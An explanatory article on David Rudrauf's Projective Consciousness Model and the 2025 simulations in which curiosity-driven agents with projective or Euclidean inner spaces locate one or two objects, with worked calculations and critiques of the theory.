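# Projective geometry as the inner space of artificial agents: the experiments of David Rudrauf and collaborators

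## What the Projective Consciousness Model says about an agent's inner space

The Projective Consciousness Model (PCM) is a mathematical theory of conscious experience. According to the theory, people experience their surroundings in a three-dimensional space laid out in perspective, running from a point of view to a horizon, and they choose actions by shifting that point of view, in imagination or by moving. David Rudrauf, a cognitive scientist at University Paris-Saclay, developed the theory with the mathematician Daniel Bennequin, the philosopher Kenneth Williford and others, including the neuroscientist Karl Friston, whose work supplies its account of action. Rudrauf, Bennequin and colleagues first stated the theory in full in *A mathematical model of embodied consciousness* (2017).

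Rudrauf's group also builds this kind of space into artificial agents. According to his University Paris-Saclay page, the aim is to test the theory's predictions about behaviour and to design social robots and interfaces modelled on human cognition. The most exact of these experiments is by two younger researchers, Grégoire Sergeant-Perthuis and Nils Ruet, with Dimitri Ognibene, Yvain Tisserand, Williford and Rudrauf. *Action of the Euclidean versus projective group on an agent's internal space* (2025) compares two simple simulated agents that differed only in the geometry of their inner space. Only the projective agent approached the object it was looking for.

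The PCM builds on global workspace theory, in which consciousness is a shared workspace of limited capacity where separate mental processes exchange information. In the group's own review, *The Projective Consciousness Model*, Rudrauf, Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues (2023) argue that this workspace is a projective space that combines contents from the senses, memory and imagination. In the PCM, an unconscious world model stores objects and their relations, and a person gains conscious access to it by taking a perspective on it. Someone about to open a door can imagine an expected visitor behind it, in the same space as the door they see, and consider what to do before touching the handle.

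### Rails, cubes and the horizon

In Euclidean space, the space of floor plans and school geometry, an object keeps its size wherever it goes, parallel lines never meet, and no point is special. But a person standing between railway tracks sees the rails draw together and meet at the horizon. Projective space adds to Euclidean space the points where parallel lines meet, which together form a "plane at infinity". Projective transformations keep straight lines straight and crossing lines crossing, but they may change lengths, angles and whether lines are parallel.

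The agents in the 2025 paper use one particular transformation to get from the world to their inner space. Let z be the distance of a point straight ahead of the agent, and x and y its position across the line of sight. Then

ρ(x, y, z) = ( x/(γz+1), y/(γz+1), z/(γz+1) ).

The number γ sets the strength of the distortion. When γ = 0, nothing changes and the space is Euclidean. When γ = 1, a cube one metre wide whose near face is one metre away becomes a truncated pyramid, with a near face 1/2 wide, a far face 1/3 wide and a depth of 1/6. If the near face is ten metres away, the faces are 1/11 and 1/12 wide and the depth is only 1/132, so the cube looks almost like a flat square. However far away an object is, its inner distance never exceeds 1/γ, where the horizon lies. The inner space is still three-dimensional, unlike a photograph. The choice of formula rests on an assumption in *Modeling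 the subjective perspective of consciousness* (2020), an earlier PCM paper, that distortion appears only away from the observer's own position.

Mathematicians handle such transformations by giving each point a fourth coordinate, (x, y, z, 1), multiplying by a 4 × 4 matrix, and dividing the result by its last entry, which is γz+1 in the formula above. Because of the division, multiplying the whole matrix by a nonzero constant does not change the result, so matrices that differ only by such a constant represent the same transformation. The invertible matrices, with those that represent the same transformation counted as one, form the projective group, PGL4(R).

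### Why a step is a transformation

When a walker steps towards a tree, the tree stays where it is, but its place in the walker's view changes, and so does the place of everything else. Every step or turn changes the view in this way, and the walker can undo the change by stepping or turning back. Two steps in a row amount to one larger change. Such changes form a "group", a set of operations in which any two combine into another operation in the set, each has an inverse, and one does nothing. A group "acts" on a space when each operation moves the points of the space and combining operations has the same effect as carrying them out in turn.

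For a move m, the agent's transformation ψ_m takes a point in the current inner space back to its place in the world, then computes where that place will appear from the new position. In the Euclidean agent, ψ_m is always a rigid movement, a member of the Euclidean group E(3). In the projective agent, it is a member of PGL4(R), and equal steps can change inner distances by different amounts. With γ = 1, a one-metre step towards a tree four metres away reduces its inner distance from 0.80 to 0.75, while the same step towards a tree two metres away reduces it from 0.67 to 0.50.

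An agent can therefore work out how a move will change its view before making it. Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues treat the bodily move and the inner change of perspective as two aspects of the same thing. Their Euclidean agent also has a first-person frame, centred on itself with its own axes for ahead, right and up, but objects in that frame do not change size with distance.

### Curiosity as expected information

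The rule for choosing comes from active inference, a framework that Friston and others developed. An agent's "beliefs" are probabilities over the possible states of its surroundings, which it updates with each observation. Rorot (2021) explains in *Bayesian theories of consciousness* that, in the general theory, an agent can respond to a mismatch between prediction and sensation in two ways: it can revise its internal model, or act so that its sensations come closer to the prediction. Both reduce "free energy", a computable upper limit on how surprising the sensations are. In the full PCM, this gives actions two kinds of value: affective value, which is how well the expected outcome suits the agent's preferences, and epistemic value, which is the information the agent expects to gain.

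Let X be the position of the object in the inner space, with q(x) the agent's current belief about it, and let Y be the next observation. Epistemic value is the mutual information between them:

C(Q_X) = ∫ p(x, y) ln [ p(x, y) / ( p(y) q(x) ) ] dx dy.

C is the average amount by which the next observation will shift the agent's belief about where the object is. Suppose a toy is in one of four boxes, each equally likely. If a look will reveal the right box, C is ln 4, or about 1.39. If it will reveal only whether the toy is in the left pair or the right pair, C is ln 2, or about 0.69. If the agent is blindfolded, C is 0.

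To rate a move, the agent applies ψ_m to its whole belief and computes C for the result. It does this for every available move, one step ahead, and takes the move with the highest C. Geometry affects C because ψ_m may stretch or squeeze the region where the object might be, while the sensor's blur, ε, stays the same size in the inner space.

The agents in the 2025 experiments are driven only by curiosity. They have no preferences and get no reward for finding the object. This isolates the effect of geometry, which is the only difference between the two agents, but it leaves out the affective half of the PCM.

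### The case from human experience

The group starts from how things look. In *The Projective Consciousness Model and Phenomenal Selfhood*, Williford, Bennequin and colleagues (2018) point out that objects seem to grow as they approach and that a rectangular table looks like a trapezoid from most angles, though people take both size and shape to be constant. They conclude that a field of experience with a point of view cannot be Euclidean, because Euclidean space has no privileged point and no horizon. But a point of view alone does not rule out Euclidean space, since anyone can choose an origin and axes in it, and the Euclidean agent of 2025 has both. The argument therefore has to rest on the horizon and the changing sizes.

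Evidence from the other senses suggests that people place what they see, hear and feel in one common space. In the rubber hand illusion, people come to feel their own hand at the position of a fake one they can see. A ventriloquist's voice seems to come from the puppet. People blind from birth can draw how an array of objects would look from an imagined standpoint about as well as blindfolded sighted people can. Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues cite all this in support of the PCM, but most of it bears on whether a shared space exists and hardly at all on its geometry. A 1937 experiment by Blumenfeld bears more directly on the geometry. He asked people to construct parallel lines by feel, and the lines spread apart towards the person, as one would expect if touch too had a perspective. His methods had weaknesses, as the 2025 paper concedes.

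The group's most developed test case is the Moon illusion. The Moon usually looks larger near the horizon, although it covers the same angle of the sky wherever it stands. In *The Moon Illusion explained by the Projective Consciousness Model*, Rudrauf, Bennequin and Williford (2018) propose that this happens because the brain adjusts its projective frame to make the most of the available information. Near the horizon, the landscape packs information into a narrow region, so the frame narrows and the Moon takes up more of it. High in an empty sky there is little information, so the frame widens to take in more and the Moon takes up less of it. Most people then infer that the larger Moon is closer. Because distance is inferred from size in this account, it avoids a well-known difficulty for older theories, which hold that the horizon Moon looks larger because the visual system takes it to be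 farther away, even though most people say it looks nearer.

They tested the account on six people in virtual reality, who resized a moon near the horizon until it matched moons higher up. The apparent size fell with elevation only when a landscape was in view. The PCM's curve fitted the averages better than a straight line did, but this is weak support because the sample was very small, the group estimated the curve's parameters from the same data, and no rival theory of the illusion predicts a straight line. The model also allows some observers, with different prior beliefs, to see the larger Moon as farther away, so it is compatible with either report about distance. Results from four of the five people who completed another task gave irregular support to a more distinctive prediction, that moons off to one side can look elliptical.

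Direct measurements of visual space, many of which the 2025 paper cites, are harder to reconcile with the theory. In 1950 Luneburg proposed that visual space is hyperbolic, meaning that it has constant negative curvature. Later experiments, many by Jan Koenderink and his collaborators, suggest that no geometry of constant curvature with a fixed relation to physical space can describe it, whether hyperbolic, elliptical or Euclidean. Visual space can appear hyperbolic or Euclidean depending on the situation and the distance. Pointing tasks suggest that it differs by direction, and Koenderink has argued that it may not follow the rules of linear perspective.

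The findings about curvature count only weakly against the PCM, since a projective space has no built-in distances and so no curvature of its own. Departures from linear perspective are harder to reconcile with the model. Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues reply that the overall perspectival structure is preserved, citing work by Erkelens and by Koenderink himself, and that the brain keeps recalibrating its projective frame. Such recalibration could account for a great many results, so it is hard to say what measurement would count against the PCM. The 2025 agents lack this flexibility because their frame is fixed.

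A visual space could also be non-Euclidean without being projective. *Investigation of the neural origin of non-Euclidean visual space* (2025), a study from outside the group, starts from experiments in which people judged the layout of points of light in the dark. Their judgements may not have matched a Euclidean map. The study derives a curved metric for visual space from how populations of neurons encode position.

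### Does the space have to be projective?

Rudrauf and the geometer Pierre Pansu have tried to replace this patchwork of evidence with a derivation. Rudrauf and Pansu assume four things:

- Visual input arrives by something close to central projection, as light does through a pinhole.
- The organism integrates what it perceives coherently as its viewpoint changes.
- The inner format preserves as much as possible across viewpoints and adds as little structure as possible.
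- The organism controls its viewpoint by some standard, such as seeking information.

From these premises they derive that any inner state that is rich enough for coherent first-person awareness of space, and can update itself from one viewpoint to the next, has the structure of three-dimensional projective space. Judgements of distance and angle come from a measuring scheme that is added to this structure and varies with context. They argue that a strictly Euclidean map either contains an equivalent projective layer or violates one of the premises.

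A defender of Euclidean maps would most likely reject the third premise, the demand for minimal structure. Central projection is a fact of optics, and nobody disputes that animals keep track of things as they move or that they look around for a purpose. But an animal reaching for a branch needs to know how far away it is. If the animal needs distances all the time, a format that stores them directly may be better, even if it has more structure and fewer symmetries. Surveyors work this way when they photograph a building from several sides and use these projective images to compute a Euclidean plan, drawn to scale.

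Rudrauf and Pansu could reply that the surveyor's calculation is the equivalent projective layer they have in mind. But the PCM requires projective geometry in the space where planning happens, and a brain might use it to interpret the image on the retina while still planning movements in a Euclidean space. The derivation also does not apply directly to the 2025 agents, because it assumes central projection. Those agents have no eye or camera, and their simulated sensors feed a noisy position directly into the inner space.

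### Assessments from outside the group

Wiktor Rorot, a philosopher at the University of Warsaw, compared nine theories of consciousness that draw on Friston's framework or related ones. He considers the PCM unusually broad because it addresses what consciousness is for, what it is like and how a brain might compute it. The PCM differs from the other theories in his review by explaining consciousness mainly through geometry. The common core he finds across the nine theories is the precision and complexity of an internal model, and does not include geometry. His sharpest criticism concerns the theory's use of free energy. Williford and colleagues write as if brains actually minimise this quantity. Rorot thinks such readings generally fail, because the mathematics lets scientists describe a system but does not establish what the system computes.

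Robert Worden, who has a rival theory, scores theories of consciousness by weighing the information in their assumptions against the information in the data they explain. Worden (2024), in *The Projective Wave Theory of Consciousness*, scores the PCM highly for the data it explains. A projective inner space predicts that the straight edge of a desk will look straight. A Euclidean inner space predicts this equally well, so this success does not favour either geometry.

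Worden argues that the PCM relies on assumptions it does not justify. It gives no principled reason why certain neurons produce consciousness and others do not. Neurons also seem too noisy to represent space precisely enough. A cell that fires 50 times in a tenth of a second can encode a position to about one part in seven, while Worden estimates that spatial perception needs about one part in a hundred. The brain's known maps of space are heavily distorted, so something would have to decode them into the orderly space people experience. Most theories that base spatial consciousness on neurons share these problems. Worden's last objection, which is specific to the PCM, is that he takes the model to place the projective space in the frontal cortex, where damage does not abolish consciousness. However, Rorot reports that Rudrauf's group assigns the projective computations to posterior and subcortical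 regions. If so, the objection does not apply.

Worden (2026) keeps the projective geometry but proposes that a wave in the thalamus, a structure deep in the brain, holds the model of space instead of neurons. Nobody has detected such a wave. His doubts about noise and decoding concern brains rather than simulated agents, which store their coordinates as numbers and whose programmers choose both the geometry and the noise.

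## Searching for one object: Euclidean and projective agents compared

In the group's central experiment, a simulated agent stands on a flat floor with a single object in front of it. The agent always faces the object, so it knows roughly which direction the object is in, but not exactly where it is. On each turn the agent takes a step or stays put, then gets a reading of the object's position. Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues built a Euclidean and a projective version of this agent and compared where each would go if it acted only on curiosity.

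Sergeant-Perthuis, Ruet and colleagues (2023) posted the formal analysis in *Influence of the Geometry of the world model on Curiosity Based Exploration* in April 2023 and added simulations that October. They presented a short version, *Influence of the geometry of the feature space on curiosity based exploration*, at a workshop of the machine-learning conference NeurIPS that December. The journal *Biological Cybernetics* published the full paper in January 2025.

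### One turn, step by step

Both agents run the same program, but the projective agent also passes every position through the map introduced earlier,

ρ(x, y, z) = (x, y, z) / (γz+1).

In the workshop paper, Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues note that the assumptions behind this formula leave only the value of γ open. A turn then goes as follows:

1. The agent starts with its current belief Q about where the object is.
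2. For each available move m, it applies ψ_m to this belief. The probability that the object will appear in some region after the move is the probability that the agent now gives to the points that ψ_m sends there.
3. It makes the move whose transformed belief has the highest epistemic value.
4. It receives a reading y of the object's position in the new view.
5. It updates its belief by Bayes' rule. Each possible place x gets a new probability proportional to its old probability times p(y|x), the chance of getting the reading y if the object were at x.

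The updated belief becomes the starting point for the next turn. Every turn ends with a reading, even if the agent has not moved. In the published algorithm, the reading is the object's true position in the inner space. The noise ε appears only in p(y|x), the agent's model of how far off its sensor might be.

### The theorem and its proof

For the theorem, Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues assume a very simple sensor. Its reading is equally likely to fall anywhere within a distance ε of the object's inner position, and it never falls farther away. They also assume that staying still is always possible. The theorem has two halves:

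- A Euclidean agent stays still.
- A projective agent chooses moves that bring it closer to the object, provided that it has a finite set of moves, that it faces the object after every one of them, and that ε is small enough.

Suppose the sensor gives the reading y. The object must then lie inside B_y, the ball of radius ε around y. Write Q(ψ⁻¹(B_y)) for the probability that the agent gave to this ball beforehand, with ψ⁻¹ carrying the ball back into the view from before the move. The less likely the agent thought the ball was, the more it learns from the reading. Averaging over all possible readings gives

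C = −(3/4πε³) ∫ Q(ψ⁻¹(B_y)) ln Q(ψ⁻¹(B_y)) dy.

For the Euclidean agent, ψ is a rigid movement, so ψ⁻¹ turns each ball of radius ε into another ball of radius ε. The integral runs over all such balls, and a move only changes their order. Every move therefore has the same value as staying still, so the agent has no reason to prefer one over the other.

As the projective agent approaches the object, the region around the object grows in the agent's inner space, so a reading can locate the object more precisely. The map ρ multiplies a small volume at distance z straight ahead by 1/(γz+1)⁴. Width and height each contribute one factor of 1/(γz+1), and depth contributes two. With γ = 1, a small region two metres away takes up 1/81 of its real volume in the inner space. At one metre, it takes up 1/16, so moving from two metres to one magnifies it about five times. According to the proof, the agent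 prefers the move that leaves z smallest.

This conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that the agent always faces the object. The magnification depends on z, the distance to the object measured straight ahead of the agent, so an agent free to turn could reduce z by looking away. If it turned side-on to an object two metres away, z would fall to 0 and the volume factor would rise from 1/81 to 1. By the proof's measure, turning aside would be better than taking a one-metre step towards the object. In the October 2023 version, Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues explain that they imposed the facing rule and the uniform sensor to keep the theorem provable. They acknowledge that real perception is different and give the example of visual resolution, which falls away from the centre of gaze.

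### A gap in the proof

One step in the proof that magnification increases C requires Q to be above 1/e, about 0.37. In that step, Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues argue that a smaller Q gives a larger −Q ln Q. But −Q ln Q rises with Q up to 1/e and falls only after that. The 2025 paper includes this condition, which the 2023 versions lack.

The condition can fail for ordinary steps. Just after a reading, the agent's belief fills a ball of radius ε. If a move magnifies this ball's volume by a factor D, a new reading at its centre has Q ≈ 1/D, which is above 1/e only if D is below about 2.7. The step from two metres to one has D ≈ 5.1, which is too large. Making ε smaller does not help, because D does not depend on ε.

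The proof also replaces the integral by its value at the object's position, which can rank large steps in the wrong order. For example, the direct step gives Q ≈ 0.20 and −Q ln Q ≈ 0.32. A one-metre step at 45 degrees to it ends 1.47 metres from the object and gives Q ≈ 0.46 and −Q ln Q ≈ 0.36. The approximation therefore ranks the diagonal step higher, although it leaves the agent farther from the object.

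The conclusion is safer than the proof. In the simulations, the sensor's errors follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with standard deviation ε along each axis. If the belief after a move is also Gaussian, with covariance matrix Σ, the paper's expression for epistemic value simplifies to

C = ½ ln det(I + Σ/ε²),

where I is the identity matrix. A direct approach stretches a narrow belief in every direction, so C rises, with no condition on Q.

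### A worked example

Take a two-dimensional floor with γ = 1 and an object at distance 2. Let the agent's belief have a variance of 0.01 along each axis of the inner space, and let ε be 0.1, so that the noise has the same variance as the belief. If the agent stays where it is, C = ½ ln(2 × 2), or 0.69 nats. (A nat is the unit of information that goes with natural logarithms, about 1.44 bits.)

If it advances to distance 1, the belief stretches by a factor of 3/2 sideways and (3/2)², or 9/4, in depth. The variances grow to 0.0225 and 0.0506, and C rises to ½ ln(3.25 × 6.06), or 1.49 nats. If it retreats to distance 3, both variances shrink and C falls to 0.36. The same calculation for the other directions, with steps of length 1, gives these values:

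| Move | Distance afterwards | Projective agent (nats) | Euclidean agent (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight towards the object | 1.00 | 1.49 | 0.69 |
| Diagonally forwards | 1.47 | 1.16 | 0.69 |
| Sideways | 2.24 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| Stay still | 2.00 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Diagonally backwards | 2.80 | 0.47 | 0.69 |
| Straight back | 3.00 | 0.36 | 0.69 |

The figures are first-order approximations that treat ρ as linear near the object, which is rough for a belief this broad. But the direct approach is well ahead by these figures.

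The sideways step is worth slightly more than staying still, even though it takes the agent slightly farther from the object and so should be worth less by the proof's volume rule. The projective agent locates things less precisely in depth than from side to side. After a sideways step, it sees the object from a new angle, so part of what was depth now lies across its line of sight, where it can locate the object more precisely.

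The Euclidean agent keeps narrowing down the object's position while standing still, and walking would not speed this up. Its first reading gives 0.69 nats of information wherever it stands. The update then halves its variance to 0.005, so the next reading gives 0.41 nats and the one after that 0.29.

### The simulations

In the simulations, the agent moves on a plane and its beliefs are represented as Gaussians. A projective transformation turns a Gaussian belief into a non-Gaussian one that is awkward to describe, so the program computes the mean and covariance of the result by numerical integration and replaces it with the Gaussian that has those values. The agent can stay still or take one of eight steps of equal length in evenly spaced directions, one of which always points at the object.

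In one set of runs, the agent started at (0, 0) with the object at (0, 2), and the program ran for 20 iterations. The projective agent always approached the object and the Euclidean agent never moved.

The Euclidean agent stays still because of a rule in the program. Its nine options have equal value in theory, but numerical error makes the computed values differ slightly. Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues therefore had the agent stay still whenever the value of every step was within 0.0001 of the value of staying. If the rule had broken ties at random, the agent would have wandered around the floor, still with no preference for the object. The real finding about the Euclidean agent is this lack of preference rather than its stillness. Even a tiny penalty for walking would keep the agent still without any special rule.

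In the other set, the agent stood at the centre of a 20 × 20 grid of possible object positions, and the program computed the value of each possible first step for every position except those very close to the agent. Averaged over the grid, the projective agent's epistemic value was highest for steps towards the object and fell as the steps pointed further away from it, while the Euclidean agent's was the same in every direction. The approach in the 20-iteration runs was therefore not peculiar to one starting position.

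The projective agent's highest average value was also much greater than the Euclidean agent's. This difference is harder to interpret, because beliefs that are equally wide in the two inner spaces are not equally wide in the world. In the worked example, the Euclidean agent's belief has a standard deviation of 0.1 in every direction. The projective agent's belief has the same standard deviation in its inner space, but on the floor this corresponds to about 0.3 sideways and 0.9 in depth, so the projective agent has more to find out.

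### Geometry or sensor noise?

Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues conclude that the geometry of an agent's inner space can shape how it explores. But because they fix ε in units of the inner space, changing the geometry also changes how accurately the agent can locate distant things in the world.

Mutual information does not depend on the coordinates used, as long as different positions have different coordinates. Translating the projective agent's positions and readings back into ordinary floor coordinates therefore leaves the value of every move unchanged. In those coordinates, the agent's noise is no longer constant. For small errors, it is ε(γz+1) sideways and ε(γz+1)² in depth.

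With the numbers from the worked example, the noise is 0.2 sideways and 0.4 in depth at distance 1, 0.3 and 0.9 at distance 2, and 0.4 and 1.6 at distance 3. A Euclidean agent with this sensor and the equivalent belief would get 1.49 nats for advancing, 0.69 for staying and 0.36 for retreating, the same values as the projective agent. It would approach the object because it sees better from close up.

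The reverse also holds. A projective agent whose sensor had the same accuracy in metres at every distance would gain nothing by approaching. So there are four agents to consider, and the experiment includes two of them:

| Inner space | Noise as measured in the world | Does curiosity favour approach? |
|---|---|---|
| Euclidean | Same at every distance | No (simulated) |
| Euclidean | Grows with distance, as above | Yes (follows from the model) |
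| Projective | Same at every distance | No (follows from the model) |
| Projective | Grows with distance, as above | Yes (simulated) |

Whether the agent approaches depends only on the noise level, given in the noise column. The geometry matters because it determines the noise when ε is fixed in the inner space.

This objection follows from the model's equations, and no published response to the experiment appears to have raised it. The underlying principle is familiar in research on artificial curiosity. *An Information-Geometric Approach to Artificial Curiosity* starts from the idea that a curiosity reward should depend on the agent's information about its environment and not on how it represents that environment.

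Sergeant-Perthuis and his colleagues see the geometry as a property of the inner space. He describes the project, in a summary on Sony CSL's page *Grégoire Sergeant-Perthuis*, as taking existing models of decision-making, which already rely on an internal state space, and adding a group that acts on that space. Changing the group changes how the agent explores. The sensor model in the 2025 paper is also defined entirely in the inner space, since it takes an inner position and returns an inner reading.

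The paper introduces ε as the noise of the agent's sensors, but a defender of the PCM could instead treat it as the limited resolution of the conscious workspace. Constant inner noise would then be a testable hypothesis about the mind. If it is right, people's errors in locating things should grow with distance as γz+1 sideways and as (γz+1)² in depth, and the same γ should also fit how quickly things appear to shrink. Showing only that errors grow with distance would not be enough, because ordinary two-eyed vision already produces sideways errors roughly proportional to distance and depth errors roughly proportional to its square.

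The projective format may also have practical advantages. The two agents are equivalent when the calculations are exact, but the program approximates each transformed belief by a Gaussian, and the quality of that approximation depends on the coordinates. Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues suggest in their introduction that a good representation can make learning and search more efficient. A projective space might make it easier to plan with a sensor that gets worse with distance, because the noise is then constant. The experiment did not test this, as it measured neither computing time nor how quickly each agent located the object.

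The researchers would like to try other transformation groups and more realistic sensors. Many real sensors are more accurate at close range, and a curious Euclidean agent with such a sensor would also approach the object. To isolate the effect of geometry, the researchers would have to keep the noise fixed in the world while changing the inner space. Any remaining difference would then have to come from the approximations in the program.

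## Searching for two objects with a narrow field of view

In the second simulation of their 2025 paper, Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues added another object and narrowed the field of view, so that the agent sees only the object it is facing. A curious agent now has to choose what to look at, which it never had to do with one object. On each move, it chooses a direction to face as well as a step to take. This may give the Euclidean agent, which had no reason to walk, a reason to turn.

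### What the agent believes and what it sees

The agent keeps a separate belief about each object, and a reading of one object carries no information about the other. When an object is inside the field of view, it produces a reading, and the agent updates its belief about that object by Bayes' rule as before. Otherwise, that belief stays the same.

An unseen object has no epistemic value on that turn. Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues derive this from Pearl's update rule, a method for revising beliefs on uncertain evidence. When there is no reading, the rule treats every possible reading y as equally likely. The new probability of each position x is then proportional to

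q(x) ∫ p(y|x) dy.

The integral equals 1 for every x, because the probabilities of all possible readings add up to 1 wherever the object is. The new belief is therefore the same as the old one.

The agent rates an action by adding the epistemic values for the two objects. The sum is correct because the beliefs and readings are independent, so no information counts twice. With such a narrow view, one of the two values is normally zero, so in practice the agent compares its best option for looking at one object with its best option for looking at the other.

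Each object also has its own inner frame, which always points towards that object, "as if the agent imagined it was facing" it. Turning changes what the agent sees but not these frames. The researchers did this to simplify the program and reduce computing time. It also prevents the agent from magnifying an object by looking away from it, which an agent free to turn could have done in the one-object model.

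The agent starts at (0, 0), with the objects at (−0.5, 0.75) and (0.5, 0.75). The objects are about 0.90 from the agent and 1 from each other. The initial belief about each object has a variance of 0.01 along each axis of the inner space. The researchers varied γ from 0 to 1 and ε from 0.1 to 1.0 and ran the program for 40 steps each time. They counted how many times the agent switched from facing one object to facing the other, and how many times it reached an object, meaning it could not get closer without overshooting. The second count can exceed two because the agent can return to an object.

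### Why the agent approaches, loses interest and switches

Looking at an object narrows the agent's belief about it, so another look is worth less. But walking towards the object magnifies the surrounding region in the projective agent's inner space, which widens the belief again and makes another look worth more. *Exploring how the geometry of the representation space influences curiosity-based exploration*, a conference poster by Ruet, Yan and colleagues, describes both effects. Tonglin Yan's *Research* page places the poster in Tokyo in July 2024.

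The Gaussian formulas make it possible to compare the two effects. Let r be the variance of the belief divided by ε². One reading divides the variance by 1 + r. If a step brings the agent from distance z to a shorter distance z′, it multiplies the variance by a² sideways and by a⁴ in depth, where

a = (γz + 1) / (γz′ + 1).

At the start, r is 1 if ε = 0.1, so the first reading halves the variance. If ε = 1.0, r is 0.01 and the reading reduces the variance by about 1%. A first step of length 0.1 increases the variance in depth by about 24% if γ = 1 and by 4% if γ = 0.1.

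Suppose that γ = 1 and the agent has taken one such step towards object A and received a reading. With ε = 0.1, another step towards A is worth about 0.50 nats, while turning and stepping towards object B is worth 0.81, so the agent switches. With ε = 1.0, the agent has learned so little from the reading that continuing towards A is worth more than switching to B (0.0138 nats compared with 0.0125).

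Between these extremes, the agent can complete a cycle in which it approaches one object, loses interest in it and switches to the other. The values below are calculated for γ = 1, ε = 0.4 and steps of 0.1, with both beliefs centred on the true positions. As in the earlier worked example, the calculation uses a linear approximation of the projective map near each object.

| Turn | Distance from A after looking at A | Value of looking at A (nats) | Value of looking at B (nats) |
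|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.071 | 0.071 |
| 5 | 0.40 | 0.109 | 0.090 |
| 9 | 0.00 | 0.179 | 0.097 |
| 11 | 0.00 | 0.128 | 0.096 |
| 13 | 0.00 | 0.100 | 0.096 |
| 14 | 0.00 | 0.091 | 0.096 |

The first choice is a tie because the objects are mirror images of each other. If the agent chooses A, each step towards it raises the value of the next look until the agent arrives on turn 9. It then cannot magnify A any further, so each look is worth less than the one before. On turn 14, B becomes the better choice and the agent starts towards it. Walking away from A also shrinks the region around A in the inner space, which makes turning back less attractive.

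### What happened in the simulations

At γ = 0, where the inner space is Euclidean, the agent turned back and forth between the objects more often than at any other setting and never walked towards either one. It switched between them less often at higher values of γ and more often at lower values of ε. Ruet and colleagues describe the same progression on their poster, where the agent oscillates quickly between the objects under weak distortion, slowly under moderate distortion and very slowly under strong distortion.

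The Euclidean agent switched often whatever the quality of its sensor, and the formulas explain why. After n looks at an object, the next look is worth

ln( 1 + 1/(ε²/0.01 + n) ).

This value falls with every look, whatever ε is, and walking cannot raise it. The agent therefore always prefers the object it has looked at less. When it has looked at both equally often, the values tie, so the number of switches depends on how the program breaks ties. Over 40 turns, that number must be between 20 and 39.

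This differs slightly from what the researchers expected when they proved their theorem. They suggested that a Euclidean agent with limited sight would look around until it saw the object and then stop moving. With two objects, the agent stays in place but keeps turning, because another look is always worthwhile.

Agents that switched more often generally reached more objects, because moving on sooner left time for more visits. But at the highest switching rates the number fell, because the agents turned away before they arrived. An agent that switches every turn steps towards the left-hand object, then towards the right-hand one, so its sideways movements mostly cancel out and it zigzags up the middle without reaching either.

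### Does γ control attention?

Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues interpret γ as controlling how long the agent attends to a target. At low γ the agent is "underfocused" and behaves erratically, while at high γ it can become "overfocused" and stay with one object for a long time. They add that γ and ε affect how close to optimal the resulting exploration is. Ruet and colleagues also say the distortion modulates the agent's focus.

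This interpretation fits the switching rates, but frequent switching is not a fault in an agent whose only goal is to gain information. For a Euclidean agent with ε = 0.1, 20 looks at each object, in any order, yield about 6.1 nats in total, while 40 looks at one object yield only 3.7. The supposedly underfocused agent therefore divides its looks optimally. It scores badly on objects reached, but reaching them is not part of its goal. By the end, without moving, it has reduced its uncertainty about each object's position from a standard deviation of 0.1 to about 0.02.

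The agent also turns so often because turning carries no penalty. At ε = 1.0, the value of a first look at the second object is only about 0.0001 nats higher than that of a second look at the first, but the agent still turns because it always takes the option with the highest value. Even a very small penalty for turning would make it stay with one object for much longer, with no change in geometry.

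Focus also depends on ε. Reducing ε makes the agent switch more, just as reducing γ does, so an observer who only counted switches could not tell a weakly distorted inner space from a sharp sensor. The objection about sensor noise applies here too, since a Euclidean agent whose readings became suitably more accurate at close range would switch in the same way as the projective agent.

People can also concentrate harder on one thing and then relax, whereas each simulated agent keeps the same γ throughout its run. At most, γ corresponds to a lasting trait, such as being easily distracted. Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues want to study a version that includes spatial attention and whose frame adjusts, as it does in the PCM's account of the Moon illusion.

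A more basic problem is that the agent never has both objects in one perspective, whereas a conscious subject in the PCM would. Because each object has its own frame, walking acts on the inner space as the theory requires, but turning only determines which object produces a reading. The simulation therefore provides little evidence about how a unified projective space would guide attention between objects.

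### How demanding a test of exploration is it?

The agent knows from the start that there are two objects, has a belief about where each one is, and can turn directly towards either. It only has to locate them more precisely. An agent exploring an unfamiliar room would also have to find out how many objects there were and remember which places it had checked.

The agent also plans only one step ahead. When it considers a step towards A, it ignores how that step will affect its view of B on the next turn, because it gives no weight to objects out of view. An agent that planned two turns ahead could take both objects into account and might choose a position with a good view of each.

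The researchers did not compare their agent with any other method of exploration, so it is hard to judge how well it performs at its best settings. Even an agent that just walked back and forth between the objects would be a useful comparison. With steps of 0.1, it would reach the first object after 9 steps and then make another visit every 10 steps, for a total of four visits in 40 steps. Nils Ruet's *Work experience* page links to the paper's code, so other researchers could add such comparisons.

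No human or robot data went into the choice of γ and ε either. A study from outside the group, *Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments* (2025), gives an example of fitting such a model to people. Its participants explored an environment with an unknown number of states, three of which paid money. The study modelled their choices with learning agents that sought novelty, surprise or information as well as the money, and the novelty-seeking agent described people's behaviour most accurately. This result means that the PCM's assumption that curiosity is a drive for information needs testing alongside its choice of geometry. It does not refute the PCM, because locating two known objects is a different task.

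### Extensions the researchers propose

Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues present both simulations as toy models and suggest several ways to develop them. One is to give the agent preferences about the objects, so that it has to balance learning more against going to what it already likes. This would add the affective half of the PCM. Preferences might also give the agent a reason to reach an object, which would make the number of objects reached a fairer measure of success.

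The researchers would like to compare other geometries, including a spherical map centred on the observer, which Ferreira and colleagues used in 2013 to direct a robot's attention. The researchers would first have to express that map as a group action. Such comparisons could show whether the switching pattern is specific to projective geometry or appears in any inner space that magnifies nearby things.

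The researchers also plan to use deep learning to learn the inner representation instead of writing it by hand. They would require the inner space to have a group structure but would not assume one in the sensor data. This would bring the model closer to robots and animals, which are not given an object's coordinates directly.

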